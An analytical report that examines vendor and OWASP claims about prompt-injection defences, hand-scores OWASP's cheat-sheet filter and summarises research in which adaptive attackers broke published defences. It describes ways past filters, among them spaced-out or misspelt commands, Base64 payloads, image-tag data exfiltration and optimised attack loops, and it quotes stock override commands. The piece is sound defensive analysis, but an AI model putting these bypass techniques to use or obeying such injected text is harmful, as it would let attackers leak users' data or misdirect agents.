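| Microsoft, Prompt Shields documentation | "detect and prevent attempts to manipulate your model's behavior" | Worded as a guarantee | Attackers, goals, routes | None | In the July 2025 post |
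| AWS, prompt attack documentation | The filter "will detect malicious intents in user inputs" | Worded as a guarantee | Attacker (the user only), goals | None | In a note after the worked example |
| Google Cloud, Model Armor documentation | "Prevent prompt injection and jailbreaks" | Worded as a guarantee | Goals in outline, some routes | None | Near the foot |
| OpenAI, safety guide | Limiting the user's text "helps avoid prompt injection" | Best-effort | The user, by implication | None | No specific caveat |
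| OpenAI, post on agents | Limits on impact are "effective at mitigating both prompt injection and social engineering" | Best-effort | Attacker, main goal, routes | One attack, with its success rate | In the opening paragraphs |
| Anthropic, guide to jailbreaks and injection | Layers create "a robust defense against jailbreaking and prompt injections" | Best-effort, strongly worded | Attackers, routes, some goals | None | In the advice on limiting damage |

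None of the seven documents specifies what the attacker knows about the defence or how many tries the defence can withstand. These parts of a threat model affect a measured rate the most. A buyer who wants this information will have to ask the vendor.

### Microsoft's two accounts of Prompt Shields

Microsoft's 2025 post is the best of the seven because readers can roughly work out from it what each defence covers. Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances, and deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack by design. Prompt Shields, spotlighting and system prompts are all probabilistic. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but concedes that nobody yet knows how to detect indirect injection deterministically.

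Its treatment of data leaks shows how useful this detail is. Microsoft lists four channels through which a manipulated assistant could pass a user's data to an attacker:

- an image that the user's browser fetches from the attacker's server
- a link that the user has to click
- a tool that can write to a public place
- a covert channel, in which the attacker learns one bit at a time by observing whether the assistant called a tool.

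Microsoft blocked leaks through images in ordinary code after an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported one. It has since blocked certain untrusted links in the same way. The image block fits the form of a guarantee. *A* is anyone who can get text in front of the assistant, *P* is that no image carries data out, and *e* is zero if the code is correct. The guarantee doesn't extend to the other channels on the list. If the letting agency later allowed its assistant to send email by itself, it would open a tool channel, which a block on images doesn't cover.

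The post is much less informative about how well the probabilistic defences work. Microsoft cites a paper for the claim that system prompts reduce the likelihood of injection, but doesn't say by how much. It reports that more than 800 participants produced over 370,000 prompts in LLMail-Inject, its public contest for attackers who adapt to the defences, but not how many of those prompts got past the defences. Those figures are in the research papers.

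A developer about to switch on Prompt Shields will more likely read the product's documentation, where Microsoft writes that the shields "detect and prevent" attempts at manipulation. The documentation includes a helpful table of attackers and a helpful list of the types of attack that the shields recognise, but it leaves out the word "probabilistic" and any rate of missed attacks. Under "Troubleshooting", Microsoft tells developers whose shields fail to detect an expected attack to check whether they have assigned the guardrail to the right model, whether it scans at the right point, and whether the results show an attack as detected or as filtered. These checks all concern the set-up, and Microsoft doesn't mention there that the detector may miss an attack even when the set-up is correct.

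Whether Prompt Shields "prevent" an attack depends on a setting, because the developer can have them block the attack or only annotate it. The sample response in the documentation shows a jailbreak that the shields detected but did not filter. Elsewhere in its documentation, Microsoft recommends assuming that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and designing systems to contain it. A developer who had read that advice would probably build a different application from one who had read only about Prompt Shields.

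### Claims that leave out the attacker

Google Cloud claims on its product page that Model Armor "identifies and blocks sophisticated prompt injection and jailbreaking techniques". The word "sophisticated" doesn't specify which attacker Google Cloud has in mind. It could describe someone with a list of known tricks or a team that has spent a month on this one detector.

The claim also doesn't specify which of Model Armor's three confidence settings it describes. Google uses the word "prevent" for all of them, although they amount to three different detectors. According to the documentation, customers choose how confident Model Armor must be before it flags something. At "High" it flags only near-certain violations, while at "Low and above" it flags even the slightest sign of one, along with many harmless messages.

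Google's advice on choosing between the settings is also inconsistent. Google suggests that the most sensitive setting may suit prompt injection, where a missed attack is critical, but later recommends starting with one of the less sensitive settings to minimise false positives. Its example configuration uses the middle setting, or "High", which catches the least, for applications like Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses. Google's table comparing the settings has a column headed "Detection probability", but the column contains descriptions instead of probabilities.

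Numbers don't help without a threat model. On its product page for *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS claims that its safeguards help customers "block up to 88%" of harmful text and images, but it doesn't identify the test. "Up to" also sets only a maximum, so a filter that blocked 20% would satisfy the claim, whereas a guarantee limits how often the attacker succeeds. Further down, AWS writes that the same content filters "help protect against prompt attacks", but it gives no figure for those attacks there. A hurried reader could easily assume that the 88% applies to them.

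AWS introduced the Standard tier in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), promising "strengthened defense" against prompt attacks and several other categories. A buyer deciding whether to change tiers would want to know how much stronger the defence is and against whom, but the announcement doesn't include either detail.

OpenAI's advice to limit how much a user can type is modestly worded, and it helps against one type of attacker. Anthropic notes in its research on jailbreak detectors that some jailbreaks flood a model with very long prompts, which a length limit would stop. But the example injection in OpenAI's guide is a single short sentence, which fits into any text box. A limit on the user's text also has no effect on an email or web page that someone else wrote.

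### Attackers weaker than the reader's

AWS does identify an attacker, who is the user. It defines prompt attacks as "user prompts" meant to get round a model's safety training, override the developer's instructions or extract confidential information. In its example of prompt injection, a bank's customer tells the bank's assistant to forget what came before, act as a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. A bank may well want to stop that, but the letting agency's users are its own staff, and the hostile text will arrive in tenants' emails.

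Following AWS's documentation might even leave that route open. AWS has developers put tags around the user's input, and the filter evaluates only what is inside them, so that it doesn't mistake the developer's own instructions for an attack. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* adds that applications which search documents may need to evaluate only the user's input and leave out search results and conversation history. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but leaving out search results switches off the filter on one of the main routes for indirect injection.

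AWS plainly knows about indirect injection. Its blog post *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, republished by HKU SPACE, is entirely about it, but a developer has to find that post as well as the filter's documentation.

AWS's *Prompt injection security* assigns responsibility for preventing prompt injection to the customer. It compares the problem to SQL injection and recommends escaping special characters and using parameterised queries. David C's warning about that comparison applies here. Escaping can stop a user from imitating the special tokens that mark roles in a prompt, and parameterised queries protect any database behind the application. But a prompt has no equivalent of the parameterised query, so customers can't prevent prompt injection the way they prevent SQL injection. The document leaves them responsible for the remaining risk without estimating its size.

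The attackers in vendors' examples also tend to be unskilled. AWS, Google Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic all illustrate injection with a blunt command to disregard earlier instructions. In Google's example, the user also demands secret keys, and Model Armor blocks the message. The restructuring memo in OpenAI's 2026 post is much harder to catch. According to OpenAI, the detectors that vendors call AI firewalls don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind, because recognising them is as difficult as recognising a lie, and the detector often lacks the necessary context. A product will probably pass a buyer's test if the buyer uses the vendors' examples, but the result will show little about whether it can catch attacks like the memo.

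Anthropic's guide recommends putting third-party text inside a JSON string, a standard format in which any quotation marks in the text have to be escaped, so that an attacker "cannot close a quote or tag" and break out. For programs that parse JSON, this is a guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives. But the model doesn't parse the string. It predicts tokens from it, as it does from everything else in the prompt. Anthropic also writes that the encoding makes it "unambiguous" that the text is data, which a reader could take to mean that the model will treat it as data. Escaping stops an attacker from breaking out of the string by tampering with the punctuation, but it doesn't stop one from putting a persuasive memo inside the string.

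Besides using JSON, Anthropic's guide advises developers to withhold secrets that Claude doesn't need, run tools in a sandbox and keep permissions narrow, "so that a successful injection can do minimal damage". This is good advice for anyone, and by giving it Anthropic concedes that injections will sometimes succeed.

### Caveats that a buyer won't see

Google openly documents Model Armor's limitations, but lists them after sections on thresholds, enforcement, file types and images. The service examines each prompt and response separately and doesn't track the conversation, so it can't detect an attack spread over several messages. It doesn't decode text in Base64, hexadecimal or similar encodings, whereas Microsoft lists encoded attacks among the types that Prompt Shields recognises. Model Armor also scans only the first 256 web addresses and doesn't screen images embedded in files. A competent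 developer could deal with some of these gaps, for example by decoding text before screening it. But the person who approves the purchase may read only the product page, which mentions none of them.

AWS puts its most important caveat in a clearly marked note in the middle of its documentation. With two of the commands for running a model, the filter ignores prompt attacks unless the developer has added the tags. The developer who writes the code will probably see that note, but a manager who has read on the product page that the filters help protect against prompt attacks has no reason to ask whether anyone added the tags.

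Sometimes a vendor puts a claim and its caveat in different documents. On its public page about prompt injection, OpenAI tells ordinary users that automated systems "continuously scan for and block prompt injection attempts in real time". In a post for developers, it says that such systems usually miss fully developed attacks. Both statements can be true, since a scanner can block many attempts and still miss the best ones, and the public page also describes other layers of defence. But readers of the public page have to decide whether to give an agent access to their email, and they would benefit from the caveat at least as much as developers do.

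A short notice can omit a caveat too. In July, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that a new feature of its email security product "detects and blocks" prompt injection in messages. According to the notice, the product automatically quarantines "high confidence" threats. The blocking therefore applies most clearly to attacks detected with high confidence, and an administrator would have to ask what happens to the rest.

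### What vendors could reply

Vendors have a reason to leave a full test report out of their documentation, which exists to explain how to use a feature. Long warnings might make the instructions harder to follow. But vendors could write "screens for" instead of "prevent" without making the text noticeably longer. Their documentation also already contains more than instructions. Google's table of settings has a column on the risk of false positives, and one more column could give measured rates of missed attacks. The need to keep instructions simple doesn't apply to product pages, which are there to help people decide whether to buy.

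All the vendors except Microsoft also tell customers in these documents to run their own tests. AWS recommends benchmarking different configurations, Google suggests a set of known good and bad examples, and OpenAI and Anthropic recommend red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. This is sensible, since only the customer knows what the application does. But known bad examples are a static test, which can't show how well the product resists an attacker who adapts to its defences. The vendor has seen attacks on many customers, so it is better placed than a customer such as a letting agency to test against adaptive attackers and publish the result.

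One could also reply that products change every month, so any figure would soon be out of date. Detectors do change quickly. Microsoft continually updates Prompt Shields as new techniques appear, and OpenAI shipped a security update to its browser agent after its own testing uncovered a new class of attacks. OpenAI describes defence against evasion as an ongoing engineering problem, "not a one-time fix".

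But a vendor can put a date and a version number next to a figure. An undated "prevents" also goes out of date, and the reader can't tell when. An early version of Anthropic's guide, *Mitigating jailbreaks & prompt injections*, claimed that Claude was "far more resistant" to such attacks than other major models and cited a 2023 newspaper article. A later version kept the comparison, dropped the citation and credited Anthropic's training methods instead. The current English guide has no comparison, only the statement that Claude is "inherently resilient". Removing the comparison was an improvement, since rivals' models had changed and the evidence was old. But a developer who read the guide at any of these stages couldn't have known how long its claim had held or whether it still did.

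Vendors do update other details. The Chinese version of the guide, *缓解越狱和提示注入*, recommends the newer model Haiku 5.5 for screening users' messages. It warns that the model's own safety classifiers may block the screening request, and says developers should then treat the message as harmful. Anthropic evidently checked how the new model behaves in this role, but the guide doesn't give a detection rate from that check, which would take only one more sentence.

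A threat model contains no attack text, which largely answers the most serious objection to publishing one, that detail could help attackers. A sentence such as "we tested this against attackers who knew the design and had a thousand tries each, and 12% succeeded" would tell an attacker little more than that repeated attempts sometimes work. Vendors do have good reason to withhold the exact messages that get past their detectors until they have fixed the flaw, because criminals could use them immediately. Security researchers withhold similar details when they report bugs privately.

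Vendors' own conduct also weakens the objection. Google discloses that Model Armor doesn't decode Base64, which is more useful to an attacker than a success rate would be. It is right to do so, because customers can't close a gap they don't know about. Microsoft released all of the more than 370,000 prompts from its contest so that other researchers could study them. Kerckhoffs's principle also supports disclosure. If a defence would fail once attackers learned how the vendor had tested it, the buyer needs to know that before relying on it.

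## What the OWASP lists and practitioner guides promise

OWASP doesn't sell detectors, so it has less reason than a vendor to exaggerate what they can do, although OWASP (2026), a press release, welcomes new industry sponsors. Its guidance is free and reaches people who would never read a vendor's documentation. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, an article from a company that sells testing tools, points out that OWASP presents its documents as awareness and guidance, but auditors and large buyers treat them as a baseline. An OWASP recommendation can therefore become a yes-or-no question on a security form that a supplier fills in.

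### The entry on prompt injection

OWASP (2024) released the 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in November 2024. Its definition of prompt injection, labeled LLM01:2025, covers any prompt that changes the model's behavior or output in unintended ways, whether or not anyone meant harm. In one scenario, a company puts an instruction in a job description to catch applications written by AI, and an honest applicant triggers the instruction by using a model to polish a CV.

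Under the heading "Prevention and Mitigation Strategies", OWASP admits that "it is unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention". It then recommends seven measures to mitigate the impact:

1. Constrain the model through the system prompt, and tell it to ignore attempts to modify its core instructions.
2. Specify an output format and check it with ordinary code.
3. Filter inputs and outputs.
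4. Give the application its own access tokens, handle the functions that use them in code, and restrict the model's access to the minimum it needs.
5. Require human approval for high-risk actions.
6. Separate untrusted content and label it clearly.
7. Simulate attacks, treating the model as an untrusted user.

The entry is honestly worded as a best-effort claim, but it makes its seven measures look equal. The first and sixth work only if the model follows the developer's instructions over the attacker's, which it fails to do in a successful injection. The fourth still works after an injection succeeds. A team that uses the entry as a checklist would count each measure the same, even though the first takes only a sentence in a prompt.

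OWASP's explanation for its admission is also less convincing than the admission itself. OWASP blames the "stochastic influence" in models, meaning that they choose each token partly at random. Developers can remove most of this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but attacks still work. OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, written for programmers, acknowledges that a temperature of zero gives minimal protection against one kind of repeated attack. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that temperature had no notable effect on how susceptible models were to injections. A reader who believed OWASP's explanation might lower the temperature and feel safer without good reason.

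OWASP writes that preventing jailbreaks effectively requires ongoing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. Few of the entry's readers can make those updates, because they build on someone else's model.

### The 2026 edition and the agentic list

OWASP (2026) replaced that edition in August. For the first time, the project checked its members' judgment against a record of incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. A vote by practitioners still makes up three-quarters of the ranking. Prompt injection kept first place because of that vote. It would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone.

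OWASP attributes the low number of recorded incidents to a "defense effect". In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it reasons that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but Herley's objection applies. If OWASP treats a high count as evidence of danger and a low count as evidence of defence, no count could move injection down its list. The count could also be low because criminals have easier methods, or because victims mistake an injection for an ordinary model error and never report it. OWASP could start to separate these explanations by comparing organisations that spend heavily on defence with similar ones that don't.

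Invicti leaves out the uncertainty and tells its readers that low counts mean the defences are working, even if the work isn't finished. A buyer could easily take this as evidence that the products on sale work.

The new edition is blunter than the old one about prevention. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, by the training company HackerDNA, reports that the guidance on prompt injection now opens by stating that no reliable prevention exists. OWASP has also changed its explanation of the problem. Respan reports that the entry now cites the lack of any clean equivalent to a parameterised query. David C makes the same argument, which is a much better explanation than randomness. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the main advice is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach.

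The edition applies similar reasoning to system prompts. OWASP now advises developers to assume that users can discover everything in the model's hidden context, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

A second list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, dates from December 2025. The older list covers a model that is one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that can call tools, keep memory between sessions, and affect other systems. It adds risks such as goal hijacking and rogue agents. OWASP recommends reading both lists. The letting agency's assistant would fall mostly under the older list while it only drafts replies, but the agency would also need the agentic list once it let the assistant send them.

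A reader who looks up only "prompt injection" will miss relevant advice under OWASP's "Excessive Agency" entry, which rose from sixth place to third. The entry covers tools with more power than the job needs, such as an extension that should only read a mailbox but can also send from it. Respan describes the remedy as a policy engine in ordinary code that checks every privileged call again at the moment of execution. Of everything on the list, this entry best addresses an injection that has already succeeded. A citation by number needs the year, because LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and means Unbounded Consumption in 2026.

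### The cheat sheet's secure pipeline

The cheat sheet is for developers who want code they can copy. In a copy stored in July 2026, which OWASP may have revised since, the centrepiece is a class named SecureLLMPipeline. It puts each request through four layers:

1. A word filter searches for four phrases typical of attacks and for six single words, such as "ignore" and "system". It also looks for misspellings of those six words in which the inner letters have changed places. If it finds anything, it refuses the request.
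2. An approval check gives the request points for suspicious words and sends it to a person if it scores three or more.
3. A cleaning step removes the four phrases again, cuts the text to 10,000 characters and puts it into a structured prompt, under a heading that marks it as data.
4. After the model has replied, an output check looks for three patterns that might indicate a leak. It also rejects any reply longer than 5,000 characters.

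The second layer implements human approval poorly. OWASP's Top 10 recommends approval for high-risk actions, but this code checks only the wording of the request. A message asking the letting agency's assistant to refund every tenant's deposit scores zero and passes without human approval.

The fourth layer, the output check, has a similar problem. One of its three patterns matches the word "instructions" followed by a colon and a numbered step, so it would reject a harmless recipe. But none of the patterns matches the headings in the sheet's own prompt templates, so the check would let through a system prompt built from those templates even if the model repeated it word for word.

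Earlier in the same document, OWASP acknowledges that such measures can do little. It cites research by Hughes and colleagues on an attack that tries many small variations of a request. With enough attempts, the attack succeeded 89% of the time against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because success keeps rising with the number of tries, OWASP concludes that rate limits and content filters "only slow attacks" and that a robust defence may need a new architecture.

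A developer who copies the class into a codebase also copies the word "Secure", but not that passage. The checklist at the end repeats the caveat as an item to tick, "Understand limitations of current defenses against persistent attacks", but a developer can tick it without changing the application.

### A security score worked by hand

The cheat sheet also includes a test. It has 14 fixed attack strings and a function that sends each one through the pipeline and returns

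security score = (replies that contain "cannot process") / 14.

Only the word filter's refusal uses that phrase. If the output check catches a leak, it replies that it "cannot provide" the information, and the function counts the attack as unblocked. The function also counts requests that go to a person as unblocked, along with ordinary refusals by the model that don't use the same two words. A developer could greatly improve every other layer without changing the score.

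So the word filter decides nearly all of the result, and anyone can work out by hand what it does.

| Group of strings | Number | Caught | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempts | 5 | 2 | A question about the assistant's instructions, a request to act without restrictions, and a command in Base64 |
| Misspelled commands | 3 | 2 | A command with a doubled letter |
| Variations on one command | 3 | 2 | The command with spaces between its letters |
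| Text typical of indirect injection | 3 | 2 | An image tag that would send data to an outside server |

The filter catches 8 of 14, for a score of about 0.57. The doubled letter gets through because the filter recognizes a misspelling only if it has exactly the same letters as the original. OWASP gives three examples of misspelling attacks, and the filter also misses the one that drops a letter.

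The filter also blocks "How do I delete my account?" It is supposed to catch scrambled versions of "delete", but the code checks only whether two words have the same length, the same first and last letters, and the same letters in between, in any order. The correctly spelled word also meets these conditions. For the same reason, the filter would block a tenant's message that the heating system has failed, or one asking the agency to ignore an earlier email.

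A programmer could fix this by making the filter skip exact matches. Two of the eight attacks would then get through, because the filter catches them only by the correctly spelled word "ignore". The score would fall from 8 of 14 to 6 of 14, although tenants could now report a broken heating system. The test includes no harmless messages, so a filter can score higher by blocking too much. A pipeline that answered every message with "I cannot process that request" would score a perfect 1.0.

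Even a genuine score of 14 out of 14 would be weak evidence that the filter is secure. OWASP prints the strings in the same document as the filter, so a developer can catch them all by adding a few patterns. There are also only 14 strings. If they were a random sample of the attacks a product will face, which they aren't, a defence that missed 19% of such attacks would still catch all 14 about one time in twenty, since 0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05. The test is also static, so it can show that the filter stops known phrases but not how well it handles attackers who adapt to it. HackerDNA warns that input filters get worse against such attackers.

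With a more modest name, the test would be a useful way for developers to check whether an update had broken the filter, which is a normal purpose for a short list of fixed cases. But "security score" suggests that the test measures how safe the application is, and a manager who sees 14 of 14 in a report has no way of knowing that it doesn't.

### How delimiters kept coming back

The third layer, a structured prompt, appears under the heading "Structured Prompts with Clear Separation", yet the cheat sheet begins by explaining that most models process instructions and data together "without clear separation". The template separates the two for a human reader. Researchers and practitioners had been arguing since at least 2023 about whether the model also keeps them separate.

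In the DeepLearning.AI course that taught delimiters that year, the instructor called them a helpful technique to "try and avoid" prompt injections and said that the model "kind of knows" what to summarise. The slide's title, "Avoiding Prompt Injections", made a stronger claim. Willison first defeated the delimiters by typing them into the input. He granted that an application could strip them out or generate random ones that nobody could guess, but then gave the example that left the delimiters intact, so his objection also covers these improved versions. It troubled him that, as far as he knew, delimiters were the first solution to prompt injection that OpenAI had put forward.

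In March 2024 Hines and colleagues at Microsoft published a more serious attempt called spotlighting, a family of three techniques. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a symbol throughout the text, for example in place of every space. Encoding converts the text into a format such as Base64, which a capable model can read without a decoder. In each case the system prompt describes the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

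Hines and colleagues tested these on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation of one simple attack that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and the older text-davinci-003. An attack succeeded only if it took over the whole reply, so a proper summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. This definition makes scoring easy, but it would not count an attack that changed one figure in an otherwise accurate summary. The researchers report the same trends under a looser definition.

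Attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded about 60% of the time. Instructing the model not to obey the document made almost no difference, and delimiters roughly halved the rate. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summaries and 8.0% for question answering, and encoding reduced it to 0.0% and 1.8%, respectively.

The abstract summarizes these results as a fall in the attack success rate from above 50% to "below 2%". On GPT-3.5-Turbo, only encoding achieved that, and Hines and colleagues advise against using encoding with this model because it made too many mistakes reading encoded text. Some of the attacks may have failed because the model couldn't decode them properly. For datamarking, which they recommend as a minimum, the rates were 1.0% on GPT-4 and zero on text-davinci-003 when the task was answering questions. "Below 2%" is therefore accurate for some combinations of model and technique but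 too low for others.

"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" doesn't recommend delimiting and includes it only for comparison. It argues that defenders must assume the system prompt has leaked, and that an attacker who has read it can forge the delimiters. For datamarking, it suggests a new random marker for every request. The chance of guessing a marker of *k* characters from a set of *N* is 1/*N*^*k*, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. This bound applies only to forging the marker, not to attacks that work without it.

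The paper also acknowledges the limits of marking. It compares the problem to early telephone networks, which sent routing signals down the same line as callers' voices. Engineers moved the signals to frequencies outside the range of speech, which ended the accidental interference. Hobbyists then learned to make the tones themselves and got free calls, until the telephone companies moved the signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues liken Spotlighting to the change of frequencies, which helps but is "not perfectly secure". The abstract, however, calls it "a robust defense", so the caveat was already weaker there, before anyone else cited the work.

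They were more sceptical of another result. Attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded less than 5% of the time when they put examples of injections and correct responses in the system prompt. They declined to rely on this figure because the examples and the test attacks came from the same limited set of known tricks. The cheat sheet's filter and its 14 strings likewise come from the same set of known tricks.

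Hines and colleagues acknowledged that nobody was sure why Spotlighting worked. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, offers an explanation based on a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. When the researchers varied the set-up, they found that this version worked mainly by disrupting how the tokenizer splits up the phrases that trigger an injection. The markers may therefore help more by garbling familiar attack phrases than by showing the model where the data is, and an attacker could perhaps choose other phrases. The researchers also expect the defence to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

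Microsoft's July 2025 post repeats the general caveat but omits the success rates. Its example uses the same symbols, << and >>, that Microsoft's researchers had used to illustrate the technique they advised against.

OWASP published its sixth measure, "Separate and clearly denote untrusted content", eight months after the Spotlighting paper. The measure doesn't distinguish between the paper's three techniques, so a developer can comply by using the weakest. The OWASP cheat sheet uses something very close to that technique. It puts the developer's text under the heading SYSTEM_INSTRUCTIONS and the user's under USER_DATA_TO_PROCESS. Both headings are public and never change, and the cleaning step doesn't remove them if a user types them.

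For support, OWASP links to StruQ, a research project that retrains the model to follow only the instructions in a reserved part of the prompt, and filters the reserved markers out of the user's text. The template borrows the layout without the retraining or that filter, so StruQ's results don't apply to it. (Both StruQ and Spotlighting later failed against adaptive attackers.)

Later guides repeat the advice with less and less of its context. SC Media, relaying OWASP's measures, writes that telling a model explicitly what it can and cannot do "limits the surface area for direct prompt overrides". Hines and colleagues had measured almost no benefit from this kind of instruction on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Newer models have had more training in following such instructions and may do better, but the claim would need a newer measurement to support it. Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Mitigation Resources*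 links to OWASP's entry alongside articles on the "sandwich defense", which repeats the developer's instruction after the untrusted text, but a developer can't tell from the list of links which is stronger.

The advice is now given to software as well as people. skills.sh's *Prompt Injection Security Review*, a set of instructions for automated code review, names LLM01:2025 and the cheat sheet as its primary authority. It rates a flaw "critical" when attackers can exploit it and the application has no mitigation, and "high" when the mitigation is only partial. Under those definitions, adding the cheat sheet's word filter could improve an application's rating, even though the filter would still let through a question about the application's instructions.

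### The case for a baseline list

OWASP could fairly reply that a checklist shouldn't be read as a test report. Its project leads credit the 2023 list with raising awareness, and Willison, in the same post where he attacked the advice on delimiters, said raising awareness was the best anyone could do for the moment. OWASP is good at raising awareness; people downloaded the 2026 edition more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours. Reading even a mediocre list will probably lead a team to ask where its application takes in outside text, a question it wouldn't ask if it had never heard of indirect injection.

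The code in the cheat sheet is evidently a sketch, too. The version for OpenAI's service calls a method that it never defines, so a developer who pasted it in unchanged would get an error as soon as a request passed the first two layers. Being a sketch excuses many of the code's flaws, but not the score, because a developer who fixes the code will have a misleading number to show people.

The advice on least privilege is sound. Suppose the letting agency connects its assistant to the rent ledger through a read-only database account, as the cheat sheet suggests. A tenant's email may then get past every filter and completely fool the model, but the assistant still can't change the rent. In this guarantee, *A* is anyone who can get text to the assistant, *P* is that the assistant never alters the ledger, and the database enforces *P* whatever the model outputs. The agency doesn't have to detect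 the attack, or even know that this kind of attack exists.

It does have to let the assistant read the ledger, so an injection could still put one tenant's arrears into a reply to another. In some applications, even the minimum privilege is enough for an attack to do harm. In one of OWASP's own scenarios, an applicant splits an instruction across different parts of a CV, and the model evaluating the CV then recommends the applicant. This attack requires no tools, because it only changes the evaluation that the employer uses the model to produce.

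## Adaptive attacks and the defences they broke

OWASP's 14 test strings are the same for every application, whatever defences it has. Most of the low attack success rates that makers of defences report come from fixed attacks like these. But someone trying to get past a particular filter can also try an input, see what happens and revise it. Since 2025 several research teams have attacked published defences in this way, and many defences that had looked nearly perfect in their makers' tests let through a large share of the attacks.

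### Static, transfer and adaptive attacks

A static attack comes from a fixed set written without regard to the defence under test. A tenant uses one if she copies a well-known injection from a website into an email to her letting agency's assistant. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the input against one system and then tries it on another, as the tenant would if she first perfected her email on another agency's assistant. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the input against the defence under test, as she would if she used her own agency's reply to rewrite her email.

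*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much these differences matter by having three leading models attack and defend in 21 scenarios, such as an assistant that has to judge a submitted paper or keep a password secret. The attacking model had up to 15 tries and could see the defender's earlier replies. The researchers then replayed the inputs from 62 contests the attacker had won. The inputs worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% against the other two. Inputs that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A defence can therefore look strong in a transfer test just because the attacks were developed against an easier target.

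Attackers who adapt can do better than attackers who only get many tries. In three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared two groups of attackers with the same number of tries. Those who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and those with no memory of them won none.

A test intended to be adaptive can also fail to adapt. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a training method against prompt injection, ran an optimising attacker against its own model. The optimiser got no signal about which of its candidates were better, so it could not improve them. The paper left these runs out of its results rather than reporting a success rate of zero, on the grounds that a failed optimisation is no evidence of robustness, and limited its claim to static attacks.

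### The same cycle in image classifiers

Adaptive attacks had already broken defences for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can alter a picture so that the classifier mislabels it, and many teams published defences against this. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise the history in *AutoDojo*. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many defences with high scores against fixed attacks broke once the attack took account of them. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, whose makers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

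Testers of image classifiers could run standard algorithms that needed little computation and broke weak defences more reliably than any person could. Nasr and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, point out that no equally dependable algorithms exist for language models, where skilled people still routinely do better than software. They think language model defences are tested worse than image defences were a decade ago, because many teams just reuse old lists of attacks.

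### Twelve defences in four families

Nasr and colleagues, whose affiliations included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich, released *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked four types of defence against injection or jailbreaks, twelve defences in all. Others had done similar work on a smaller scale. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences against indirect injection in 2025, each more than half the time.

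Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Robust prompt optimization (RPO), which is meant to stop jailbreaks, uses an optimiser to find a passage that makes known attacks fail when a developer adds it to the prompt.

Three other defences change the model through training. StruQ and MetaSecAlign (from *Meta-SecAlign*) train it to ignore instructions inside data. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks by training the model to divert the internal states that lead to harmful output before it produces any.

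Four of the defences are detectors. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, has a proprietary design.

The last two defences rely on a hidden check. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the untrusted text, since the user's request was absent from the second run.

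### How the attackers searched

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. At the highest level, called white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how any change to the input affects the output. At the next level, the attacker can only send inputs and see the model's scores for each possible token or label. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text or label.

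They did not tightly limit computing power at any level, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computing power it took to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors isn't secure in the sense that cryptography is.

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each came to success, keeps the promising ones and revises them. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

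- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to estimate which token to change next. They are unreliable on text, and the researchers used them only against RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to attack, rewarding it for inputs that score well. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions per case, and it received the section of each defence's paper that explains the method.
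- Evolutionary search has one language model rewrite the best earlier attempts while another grades the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per case.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The competitors weren't told whether a defence was present, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. 

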